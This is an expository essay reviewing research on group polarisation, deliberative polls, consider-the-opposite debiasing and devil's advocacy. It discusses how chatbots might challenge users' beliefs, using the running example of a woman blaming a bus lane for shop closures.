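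The largest body of evidence on mixed political groups comes from deliberative polls, the citizen discussions that Hewitt and colleagues used as a benchmark for chatbots. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such poll, America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13. Briefing materials gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, and nobody asked the groups to reach a consensus. A control group of 844 people answered the same poll questions without attending.

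In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of a 0-to-10 scale, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other, and most of each party was on the same side of the scale as its extreme members. After the weekend, the two parties' average positions were significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Republicans moved by 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, and Democrats moved as far on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group hardly changed.

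Parties can converge without their members becoming less extreme. If Republicans moved from 8 to 2 on a proposal where Democrats were already at 2, the gap would disappear, but the Republicans would still be three points from the middle. On an overall score for the 26 proposals, however, the more conservative participants tended to move left and the more liberal ones right, so there was some moderation. Ten months later, during a bitter election campaign, participants' views had largely returned to where they started, and Fishkin and colleagues no longer found a clear difference from the control group.

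One event might be a fluke. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, therefore pooled 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gave them 2,601 cases. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, they measured polarisation as

P = (group's average after − group's average before) × S

where S is +1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. P is positive when a group moves further towards the side it already favoured. A group that goes from 0.60 to 0.65 scores +0.05, and so does one that goes from 0.40 to 0.35.

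Groups polarised in only 45.4% of cases. The average P was −0.022, a slight shift towards the middle, about what would happen if five people in a group of 20 each moved a tenth of the scale in that direction. Individuals moved by about a fifth of the scale on average, but their movements didn't add up to a consistent shift towards the extremes.

A shift of −0.022 is too small to be good evidence that deliberation moderates people, since asking the same questions twice could produce some of it. The lack of polarisation is more informative, because most of these groups leaned one way at the start, and on Sunstein's account a leaning group should polarise even if it is mixed. More than half instead moved against their initial lean, so something besides the mixture of opinions probably kept them from polarising.

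Luskin and colleagues suggest several reasons why deliberative polls don't polarise participants. Groups don't have to make a joint decision, and organisers firmly discourage votes and shows of hands during discussion. Participants talk about what a policy would do and are not supposed to announce whether they support it. The briefings and expert panels also supply arguments that may be new to everyone in a particular group. Sunstein also attributed the lack of polarisation to the polls' unusual setting and the materials participants receive.

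### Mixing, moderators or briefings?

Two experiments in Finland help separate these explanations. In 2012, researchers invited people from the Turku region with clear views for or against immigration to spend a day discussing it. They randomly assigned 207 participants to either like-minded groups or groups with four people from each side. Every group had the same factual briefing, a trained moderator, and rules about respecting others and giving reasons, so the groups differed only in their mix of opinions.

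On a 14-point index where higher scores meant more favourable views of immigration, the scores of opponents in mixed groups rose from 4.33 to 6.12. Supporters in mixed groups didn't change significantly. Opponents in like-minded groups also became more favourable, by 0.67 points, although the theory predicted they would become more opposed. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more favourable still, which was the only sign of polarisation. Knowledge improved about equally in all groups, with correct answers rising from 43% to 63% overall.

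Comparison with the control group, whose members stayed at home, suggests that the mix of opinions mattered. In that group, opponents rose by 0.49 points and supporters fell by 0.51, so the two camps moved about 1.0 point closer. The camps moved about 1.8 points closer in the mixed groups but less than 0.7 in the like-minded groups, a smaller change than in the control group. By the end of the day, 14 of the 44 opponents in mixed groups had switched sides, compared with 6 of the 42 in like-minded groups. However, the like-minded opponents started closer to the middle, so they had less room to move toward it.

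It is hard to predict who will become more extreme and who will become less so. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, returned to the immigration experiment and compared participants who had moved in each direction. These participants did not differ in social background or in cognitive or emotional profile.

The second experiment kept every group like-minded and varied the moderation. In *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) had 187 Finnish speakers discuss the status of Swedish, Finland's other national language, for two hours. Supporters and opponents of Swedish met separately. Half the participants had discussion rules and an active moderator, and the other half talked freely while the moderator only watched. Everyone received the same neutral fact sheet.

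People in the free discussions moved 0.31 points further towards their own side on a 14-point index, while those in the moderated discussions moved 0.16 points back towards the other side. The difference of 0.47 points was significant on a one-sided test but is only about 3% of the scale. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) also found that like-minded groups polarised when they discussed a linguistic minority freely, but not when they discussed it under deliberative norms.

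The moderated groups had a procedure for discussion but no members who held the opposing view. Lindell and colleagues describe the moderator's job in such a group as encouraging people to examine their own arguments critically and to remember that others outside the room disagree, perhaps with good reason.

The two Finnish experiments allow a rough comparison of mixing and moderation. Mixing opinions made a difference of about half a point per person or a little more in the immigration groups, which all had moderators. Moderation made a difference of about half a point in the language groups, which were all like-minded. The two effects seem to be similar in size, but the topics differed and the samples were small, so a more precise comparison isn't possible. No experiment here varied both at once, so it isn't clear whether the effects add up.

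Briefings alone look weaker. The free discussion groups in the language experiment had the same fact sheet as the moderated ones and still polarised. Fishkin and colleagues also note that when researchers have tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. But people read those briefings before or instead of a discussion, whereas a chatbot can bring up a fact just when it counts against what the user has said.

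### What carries over to one person and one chatbot

The argument-pool explanation applies best to chatbots. A group can miss arguments because its members don't know them, but a chatbot can usually produce them all, so its effect depends on which ones it mentions. In the bus lane example, an agreeing chatbot could give Dana the two arguments for blame that she hasn't heard and move her from 70 to 90 without any neighbours. A balanced chatbot would give her all the arguments on both sides and move her to 50. An opposing chatbot that gave her only the four counterarguments she was missing would move her past the middle to 30, because she would know all five arguments against blame but only three of the five for it.

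This arithmetic depends on Dana accepting every argument and having heard few of them before. A chatbot has fewer new arguments to offer on questions that people have debated for years. That may help explain why the opposing chatbot in Sharma and colleagues' study hardly affected people's attitudes to subjects such as universal health care. If the group research applies to chatbots, built-in disagreement should curb entrenchment more on a local bus lane than on capital punishment.

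Agreement from a chatbot probably boosts confidence too, but with less justification. Dana would have some evidence if five neighbours had each concluded separately that the bus lane was to blame, whereas a chatbot that agrees because she has just said so gives her almost none. She may still feel equally reassured, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were swayed just as much when they thought an AI had written the reply.

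Social comparison mostly depends on real peers. Dana has no reason to measure her commitment to the high street against a chatbot's, and she won't have to face it at the next residents' meeting. Other things being equal, an agreeing chatbot should therefore push people less far than a group of allies would. An opposing chatbot also exerts less social pressure, since it can't make Dana worry about how she looks to the people who disagree with her, but she can change her mind in private without losing face. A chatbot could restore some of the comparison by telling her what most of her neighbours think, or by speaking through several characters who seem to form a group.

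Some benefits of mixed groups depend on members meeting people they disagree with. America in One Room greatly reduced affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Participants stayed with the same small group all weekend and got to know one another. A chatbot that argues the Republican case well may improve a Democrat's opinion of the argument, but it is weaker evidence of what Republicans are like than meeting them.

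Dana would also have more control over a conversation with a chatbot than over a group discussion. In a mixed group, she would hear from the doubters whether she asked or not. With a chatbot, her questions help determine what comes next, so a one-sided conversation can become more one-sided. A standing instruction to raise the other side would remove some of that control, though she could still end the conversation.

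The study by Hewitt and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. Deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but ordinary chatbots did not. However, the chatbots had only short conversations and were not told to disagree, whereas the polls involved other people, moderators and much more time, so it is impossible to say which of these differences explains the result.

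Moderation may be the easiest of them to copy. A chatbot could do what the Finnish moderators did without pretending to hold the opposite opinion. It could ask Dana for her reasons before she commits to a conclusion, and ask which of those reasons would persuade someone who uses the bus. The Finnish experiments didn't try this with a machine, and their participants had other people listening to the answers. But opinions stopped hardening there even though everyone in the room was on the same side.

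## The view that people should argue the other side themselves

The Finnish moderators' success fits some psychologists' view that people become too sure of a belief largely because they stop looking for reasons against it. On this view, the most useful objections are the ones people come up with themselves. A chatbot designed on this principle would ask Dana to argue the other side of the bus lane question instead of arguing it for her.

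Dana can hardly dismiss an objection she came up with herself as coming from someone who doesn't know the high street. Research on self-persuasion also suggests that people's attitudes change more, and for longer, when they produce the arguments themselves than when they hear them from others. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) cites classroom experiments in which students who debated against their real opinions became less polarised.

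But Dana can only use what she knows or can work out. In the earlier arithmetic, she knew three arguments for blaming the bus lane and one against, which put her at 70. If she overlooks the one against, she ends up at 80. Asking her to consider the opposite could bring her back to 70, but she would have to think of something new to go lower. An opposing chatbot could bring her down to 30 by giving her arguments she had never heard.

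### Why telling people to be fair isn't enough

The classic test is *Considering the Opposite*, in which Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments with 150 people. In the first, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about two studies, one suggesting it deters murder and one suggesting it doesn't. The researchers asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have given the same study the same rating if its results had favoured the other side. A third group got neither instruction.

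People with no special instruction found the study on their own side more convincing (biased assimilation) and said their original views had grown stronger. Asking people to be unbiased made little difference, but asking them to consider the opposite largely removed both effects. People who already believe they are being fair presumably don't know what to change when asked to be fair, whereas considering the opposite gives them a specific check to make.

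The second experiment looked at how people test an impression of someone's personality. In such tasks, people checking whether a stranger is an extravert tend to ask questions that make almost anyone sound outgoing, such as how the stranger would liven up a party. This time the researchers prompted some participants indirectly, with materials that made the opposite personality more noticeable. That reduced the bias more than telling people to be fair did.

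A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the result, because the request to be unbiased made what they hoped to see more obvious but had less effect. A chatbot that reminded Dana to keep an open mind would therefore probably achieve little. When she mentions the two shopkeepers who complained, it could instead ask how much weight she would give to two shopkeepers who said the bus lane had brought them customers.

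### One reason against

Lord and colleagues could show that people judged evidence more evenly but not that they ended up closer to the truth, because there are no correct answers to check political attitudes against. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) used general-knowledge questions that did have correct answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Students and other volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%.

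In the first experiment, 68 people answered one set of questions normally. For a second set, they first listed every reason they could find for and against each answer. In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one reason against it, one reason for it, or one of each. The table shows overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

| What people wrote | Overconfidence without writing | Overconfidence with writing | Significant improvement in calibration? |
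|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points | Yes |
| One reason against their answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | Yes |
| One reason for and one against | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | No |
| One reason for their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | No |

Writing a reason in favour changed almost nothing, probably because people think of one anyway. More surprisingly, asking for one of each didn't clearly help. Koriat and colleagues noticed that in this group the reason against often only qualified the reason in favour. Dana might write that the bus lane took away parking, then object that a few spaces remain round the corner. So a chatbot that asks her for pros and cons may get a weaker objection than one that asks only for the best reason she could be wrong.

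People found arguing the other side surprisingly hard. Koriat and colleagues had to drop 11 of the 66 people in the group writing reasons against, because they had written only or mostly reasons in favour. Writing a single objection helped modestly. The improvement in calibration was statistically significant, but the drop in overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points was not.

### A push in one direction

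An experiment on anchoring suggests that considering the opposite can also work on experts in their own trade. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just considered. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German mechanics and dealers, supposedly to find out whether a dent was worth repairing. The experimenter gave each of them his own view of the car's price, either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what they thought it was worth. Before asking for the estimate, he told half of them that a friend considered his figure too high (or too low) and asked: "What would you say argues against this price?"

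Experts who weren't asked this question valued the car at an average of 2,520 marks after hearing the low figure and 3,563 after hearing the high one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among those who were asked, the averages were 2,783 and 3,130, a gap of 347, so the question reduced the anchor's effect by about two-thirds. Earlier researchers had found that warning people about anchoring didn't help, even when they told people which way it would pull their estimates.

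A second experiment, with 31 students, is reason for caution. The students considered a figure of 20% or 80%, which they believed was random, for Chancellor Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next German election. Some then listed three arguments that he would win, and others listed three that he wouldn't, before all of them estimated his chances. Estimates moved in the direction the students had argued, regardless of which figure they had seen, and the gap between the estimates of those who saw 80% and those who saw 20% didn't shrink significantly.

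Considering the opposite therefore seems to push people away from their current view, whether or not that view is mistaken. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that it can distort an accurate judgement. If the bus lane did close the shops, asking Dana to argue otherwise might make her less accurate. The technique is most useful where people are likely to be overconfident, as they are on hard general-knowledge questions but not on every belief they bring to a chatbot.

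The alternative doesn't have to be the exact opposite. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) gave 307 students the same information about two firefighters, which showed no link between taking risks and being good at the job. Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. On a 13-point scale, where 7 meant no link and higher numbers meant that risk-takers do better, the first group averaged 10.1, the second 5.9, and students who explained nothing 8.2.

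Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. Whichever pair they explained, their averages fell between 8.2 and 8.9, and none differed significantly from that of students who had explained nothing. This was true even when they had to explain second why risk-taking would make no difference, which isn't the opposite of either of the other relationships. When students gave reasons for their final answers, they often mentioned possibilities that nobody had asked them to explain. Imagining one alternative seems to have led them to think of more. A later experiment by Hirt and Markman found that the alternative has to be plausible.

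These students gave up an idea the researchers had asked them to form minutes earlier, which is surely easier than giving up a political conviction. They also felt as confident in their final estimates as everyone else. A chatbot that gets Dana to consider rising rents might therefore change what she believes about the shops without making her any less sure of her conclusion.

Settling on one cause and neglecting the others, as Dana did, also contributes to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that it was predictable. Roese and Vohs (2012) concluded in a review that encouraging people to consider other causal explanations can reduce this bias.

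### When the search for objections backfires

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for ten objections worked less well than asking for only a few. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers told most of them that one side, chosen at random, had won, and asked some to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the second of two experiments, 79 students then estimated what chance they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the result.

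Students who didn't know the result gave that side a 48% chance. Those who knew it but listed nothing said 58%, showing the usual hindsight bias. Listing two alternatives brought the figure to 54%, but listing ten raised it to 68%. The students who had to find ten rated the task much harder, and they apparently concluded that if other outcomes were so hard to think of, there couldn't be many. Other researchers have found a similar reversal in belief perseverance, the tendency to keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was made up.

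The small request wasn't shown to help here either, since 54% didn't differ significantly from 58%. Still, the backfire is consistent with the success of Koriat and colleagues' longer exercise, which asked people for every reason they could find but set no quota. People stopped after about three per question. The backfire probably comes from asking for more reasons than someone can easily produce. If Dana runs out of ideas after two, a chatbot that keeps asking could leave her more certain than before.

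Imagining how a plan could go wrong can also make people more inclined to blame its failure on things outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports this effect in premortems, where people suppose that a plan has failed and list the reasons why, although the exercise also made them less overconfident. If Dana were asked why her letter to the council might fail, she could well answer that councillors never listen, when the better answer is that she hasn't checked when the shops closed.

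### Arguing against yourself with a chatbot

Zhu and colleagues tested self-persuasion with 527 Americans who identified as Republicans or Democrats. In the first session, each person wrote about one of four issues: postal voting, federal health policy, unions, or oil and gas drilling. 469 people argued with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against their own view. The chatbot conversations were either adversarial debates or cooperative discussions, and typically lasted about 16 minutes. Two weeks later, 350 people returned to do the same task on a new issue.

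The chatbot always took the side the participant wasn't arguing. People who argued for their own view therefore heard the case against it, while people who argued against their own view heard the chatbot defend it.

Opinions moved further towards the other side when the chatbot supplied the opposing case than when people argued it themselves, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues expected. The difference was small, at 0.20 standard deviations. About 56% of the time, a random person who heard the opposing case would have moved further than a random person who argued it. Feelings towards people on the other side also improved more among those who heard the case, by a similar margin, but had worsened again by the start of the second session. Opinions on issues not discussed in the conversation didn't change.

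This counts against the idea that people are always their own best persuaders, but it doesn't test considering the opposite in isolation. In the laboratory experiments, nobody answered the objections people came up with. In this condition, the chatbot in effect agreed with people's real opinions. For example, a supporter of postal voting who had just struggled to argue against it would immediately read a fluent argument in favour. Zhu and colleagues think that seeing a knowledgeable chatbot support their view discouraged people from reconsidering it.

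The essays offer some support for that explanation. Among people who argued against their own view, those who wrote alone reported understanding the other side better than those who had a chatbot, by about half a standard deviation. Among people who argued for their own view, those who had a chatbot reported understanding the other side better, and their opinions also moved further. But the 58 essay writers were split between the two sides, so these comparisons are based on very few people.

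The participants' reluctance may also have weakened the effect. In 17.3% of cases, people told to argue against their own view failed to do so. Koriat and colleagues dropped a similar proportion of participants, 11 out of 66, for much the same reason. Both groups failed even though the researchers were paying them. Ordinary users, who can change the subject, would probably do worse.

People who argued against their own view warmed more to the other side, and reported more empathy with it, in a cooperative discussion than in a debate. A small bonus payment also raised their empathy during the conversation, but not their warmth toward the other side.

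One later result favoured self-persuasion. Between the two sessions, people who had argued against their own view with a chatbot gained 0.58 points on a questionnaire about how readily they see things from other people's perspectives. People who had argued for their own view gained 0.44 points during the first session but nothing in the following two weeks. Perhaps the first group kept thinking about the arguments they had made themselves after forgetting the chatbot's replies.

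This finding was exploratory, and the researchers hadn't adjusted it for the many comparisons they made. Neither group had a significant net gain over the whole study. So few of the essay writers came back that the researchers couldn't tell whether the rise was related to the chatbot. Someone can also get better at seeing other perspectives without becoming less certain of their own opinion.

### What a chatbot should ask

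A chatbot could do this by asking, "What would change your mind?" Unlike the laboratory questions, this one asks Dana to describe evidence she doesn't yet have. That could help, because she would set a standard before knowing which side the evidence favours. But the question is hard to answer in the abstract, and the work on hindsight suggests she might take her difficulty as a sign that nothing could change her mind. The chatbot should therefore ask an easier question about the shops first.

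Suppose Dana says she is 85% sure the bus lane closed the shops, and asks for help with her letter to the council. The chatbot replies, "Before we write it, what's one other thing that could have closed them?" Dana remembers that a landlord who owns half the street raised the rents last year. The chatbot asks what she would expect to see if rents were the main cause. She says shops would have started closing before the spring, and the landlord's tenants would have left first. The chatbot asks whether either of those would change her mind, and she says the dates would. It then suggests asking the council when each shop became empty, and offers to draft that request before the letter.

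The chatbot asks for one alternative rather than five, and doesn't ask her to list points in favour of her own view. It also doesn't reassure her that the bus lane is still a reasonable suspicion, because such reassurance might undo the effect, as it seems to have done in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. If she can't think of an alternative, the chatbot should offer the rent explanation and ask how she would check it. That would combine her own reasoning with information she lacks. Opinions shifted more when the chatbot made the opposing case, which suggests that she would often need such information. However, none of these experiments tested this whole sequence.

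It probably matters that the question is about her shops. People have advised one another to consider the opposite for centuries, but Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) doubted that such general advice does much to guide judgement. Training can work better than advice. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports a field experiment with 397 students in which a well-designed course greatly reduced four common errors for at least 16 months. One of these errors was inferring causation from correlation, which is close to what Dana did when she blamed the empty shops on a bus lane that had opened shortly before she noticed them. Sellier and colleagues (2019) also found that people who had played training games with personal feedback made better decisions in a later business case, apparently because they were less inclined to look only for confirming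 evidence.

A course takes months, though, while a chatbot can ask its question in a few seconds, when Dana is about to act on her belief. If the council's records then show that most of the shops closed after the bus lane opened, and that the landlord's tenants mostly stayed, she will have good reason to be more confident.

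## The view that assigned disagreement is easily dismissed

When Dana can't think of another reason for the closures, the chatbot has to supply one. Sceptics about role-play expect her to dismiss that reason if she has switched on a devil's advocate mode, because she knows the chatbot would have objected to anything she said.

The role of devil's advocate comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church abolished the post in 1983, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a first-person account by a psychologist who has studied the technique. The Church later asked the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against Mother Teresa, whom he had called a fraud, and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Hitchens believed what he argued, so he was close to the kind of critic the sceptics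 recommend.

### The same argument with and without conviction

The sceptics' best evidence comes from two experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues. In the first, described in Spirituality & Health, people sat in fours at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much to award someone for pain and suffering in an injury case. The participants all favoured a low award, under $150,000. They thought they were reading one another's messages, but the researchers had written them in advance. In some groups, each participant saw the others agree. In the rest, one of the others seemed to argue for a high award, either because that was her real opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

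Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter generally wrote more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in favour of their original position than the dissenter's group did. The devil's advocate seems to have given their group practice in defending what they already believed.

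Perhaps people dismiss a devil's advocate because they suspect that she doesn't believe her own arguments. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this possibility. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the researchers typed the same dissenting script every time. She was either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the script, and one known to agree with it. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

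Only authentic dissent led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. Whether the devil's advocate believed her script made no difference. The benefit disappeared once the experimenter had asked her to argue it, even when everyone knew she believed it.

In ordinary meetings, devil's advocates may also argue badly. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, points out that they have little to gain by winning and often fail to press their case. A chatbot needn't have that weakness, since it can argue an assigned position as thoroughly as any other. But weak arguments can't explain these results. The devil's advocates used the dissenter's script word for word, so their listeners must have reacted to the assignment itself.

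In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't argue with someone who is pretending. If Dana can't change her opponent's mind, she has less reason to examine her own case. This problem is extreme in a devil's advocate mode, which keeps objecting however good her reasons are. An ordinary chatbot may instead give in too easily. Neither can show the courage that Spirituality & Health considers part of authentic dissent, because a chatbot risks nothing by disagreeing.

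These experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions, not how extreme or certain their opinions became. If Dana thinks of four more reasons to blame the bus lane, she may well become more certain that it's at fault, but the experiments don't show this.

### Second best may still be better than nothing

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar gap between real and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three in which either everyone initially favoured the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from seeking mainly information that supported their favoured option. Confidence helped explain the effect, presumably because people who feel sure of a choice see little need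 to look for problems with it.

Real and assigned dissent may also work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three make a series of investment decisions. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put even more into it, was weaker in groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a member playing devil's advocate.

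Management researchers tend to think better of the technique. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy generally led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) says that past research has found the same advantage for groups, both for devil's advocacy and for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival position. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from the previous fifty years. The laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry.

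The management research is compatible with Nemeth's because it makes a different comparison. A devil's advocate can be worse than a sincere dissenter and still be better than an unchallenged expert. Nobody challenges Dana when she talks to an agreeing chatbot, so the management comparison is closer to her situation. But most participants in those laboratory experiments were students working on business strategy, who probably cared less about their plans than Dana does about her high street.

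### Moving away, not moving and moving a little

Dana could respond to an objection by becoming a little less sure, staying equally sure, or becoming surer. The last two need different explanations, though it is easy to treat them as the same failure.

Biased assimilation can explain why people don't change their minds. Lord, Ross and Lepper first showed it in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), where 48 students read the same kind of mixed evidence on capital punishment that the later consider-the-opposite experiment used. Students thought the study supporting their own side was better conducted, whichever research method it had used, and said their views had hardened.

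A numerical example shows how much this kind of bias can affect someone's beliefs. Suppose Dana is 70% sure that the bus lane is to blame (odds of 7 to 3), and the chatbot raises an objection that should halve those odds.

| What Dana does with the objection | Her odds are multiplied by | How sure she is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it full weight | 1/2 | 54% |
| Discounts it | 3/4 | 64% |
| Dismisses it | 1 | 70% |
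| Dismisses it and thinks of new points for her own side | 5/4 | 74% |

Even if Dana dismisses the objection entirely, that alone can't make her more confident than she was. She would need something more, such as new reasons to blame the bus lane. The first of Nemeth's experiments is worrying because the devil's advocate seemed to prompt this kind of thought.

Mixed evidence can more easily make people surer of their views. Suppose Dana, who is about 70% sure of her view, reads two equally strong arguments, one for each side. The one she likes doubles her odds, but she discounts the other, so it cuts them by only a quarter. She ends up 78% sure, even though the opposing argument slightly lowered her confidence. The students in the 1979 experiment could have become surer in the same way.

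A backfire occurs when an opposing message itself pushes people further from the view it presents. Fear of this grew after Bail and colleagues (2018) published *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*. They paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following an automated Twitter account that reposted messages from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Republicans became substantially more conservative, while Democrats became slightly more liberal, though that change was not statistically significant.

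Other researchers have looked hard for backfire and rarely found it. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, corrected false or misleading political claims on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose issues on which they expected people to resist, but none of the corrections backfired. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found that people's views either moved towards the evidence or hardly changed. They randomly assigned the information people saw, whereas everyone in the 1979 experiment read both studies and then judged how their own views had changed.

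Bail and colleagues' result could still be right. Wood and Porter measured whether people accepted particular facts, and someone can accept a correction without changing their mind about a policy. The Republicans on Twitter also received a month of messages from political opponents, none of which responded to the Republicans' reasons. A chatbot that asks Dana when each shop closed is much more like the factual corrections, but people might respond worse to one that sounded like a spokesman for the other party.

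A chatbot's objection is therefore more likely to have a small effect or none than to backfire. But researchers who find no average change can't assume that everyone ignored the objection. If ten people move five points towards the chatbot's position and ten move five points away, the average doesn't change. Opinions would be more spread out than in a neutral control group, though, so the spread is worth reporting as well as the average.

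### Language models as devil's advocates in groups

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that used GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. In the study, 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw a prediction from a separate AI system. In most groups, a chatbot with a red skull icon joined the discussion, and participants knew it was a devil's advocate. It challenged either the AI system's prediction or the majority opinion in the group. Some versions spoke only at the start, and others replied throughout.

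Groups became significantly more accurate only when the chatbot challenged the AI system and replied throughout. Challenging the group's own majority, the test most relevant to entrenchment, had no significant effect. But only 40 groups had a chatbot that challenged the majority, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. The chatbot's arguments were sometimes repetitive, and one participant proposed to "Let the devil dance by its own". Chiang and colleagues suggest that their devil's advocate may also have lacked the persuasive power of an authentic dissenter or threatened people's confidence.

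*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing authenticity. The study put 96 people in Korea into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors helped decide the junior's bonus, and the instructions steered the junior towards a riskier choice. Each group made one decision without AI and one with a GPT-4o chatbot that joined in after every eight messages. In half the groups, the chatbot made only its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send it objections privately, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this.

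Juniors rated their satisfaction with the group's decision at 5.1 out of 7 when the chatbot made its own counterarguments. When it could relay their objections, they averaged 3.3 and felt less safe disagreeing than they had without AI. Several said the group had overlooked the objections they sent through the chatbot, and seniors admitted to disregarding what it posted. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said.

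In Lee and colleagues' study, a sincere objection may have been less persuasive because it appeared to come from a machine, much as a sincere argument in Nemeth's second experiment lost its benefit because someone had assigned it. But Lee and colleagues never had juniors post the same words under their own names, so it isn't clear that the seniors would have paid more attention to a person. Groups went along with the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

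The chatbot's own counterarguments may have helped juniors mainly by giving them company. One participant no longer felt like the only one standing out from the group. Nemeth says similarly in her Behavioral Scientist interview that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. That benefit wouldn't reach Dana, who has no majority to stand up to when she is alone with a chatbot.

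*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* also found that a chatbot's counterarguments made people more satisfied, this time seniors as well as juniors. However, the juniors' scores match those from the counterargument groups in the later study, so the two papers probably describe the same 12 groups. Greater satisfaction doesn't show that anyone reconsidered a belief, either.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear improvement in decisions. In the study, 138 groups of three strangers tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so a group could be sure of the answer only by pooling what its members knew. In some groups, a chatbot built on GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and played devil's advocate when people agreed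 too quickly. It didn't know which candidate was best. All three members chose correctly in 56.5% of the groups with the chatbot and 32.6% of those without it.

The researchers told the model not to name the type of intervention it was making, so its objections came without a devil's advocate label. That may have made them harder to dismiss, but the experiment didn't vary the label or test the objections separately from the summaries and encouragement. The groups also had real disagreements, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate. As in Greitemeyer and colleagues' experiment, assigned dissent may have worked partly because it gave people a chance to raise doubts they already had.

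People can also take an objection seriously when they know it is artificial. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to each redesign a city website for reporting problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, some students simply reviewed their work. Others followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people the site would affect. The rest received deliberately blunt objections that a chatbot had written from those people's points of view, and the researchers told them the objections were synthetic.

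Students who received the objections or followed the written steps reported reconsidering more and made more improvements than those who only reviewed their drafts. Those with the chatbot also came up with more new ideas, and discarded more, than those with the written steps. Han and Martelaro's results count against the idea that people automatically ignore a critic they know to be artificial, although a first draft is much easier to give up than a conviction, and the students could tell the chatbot which objections were useful.

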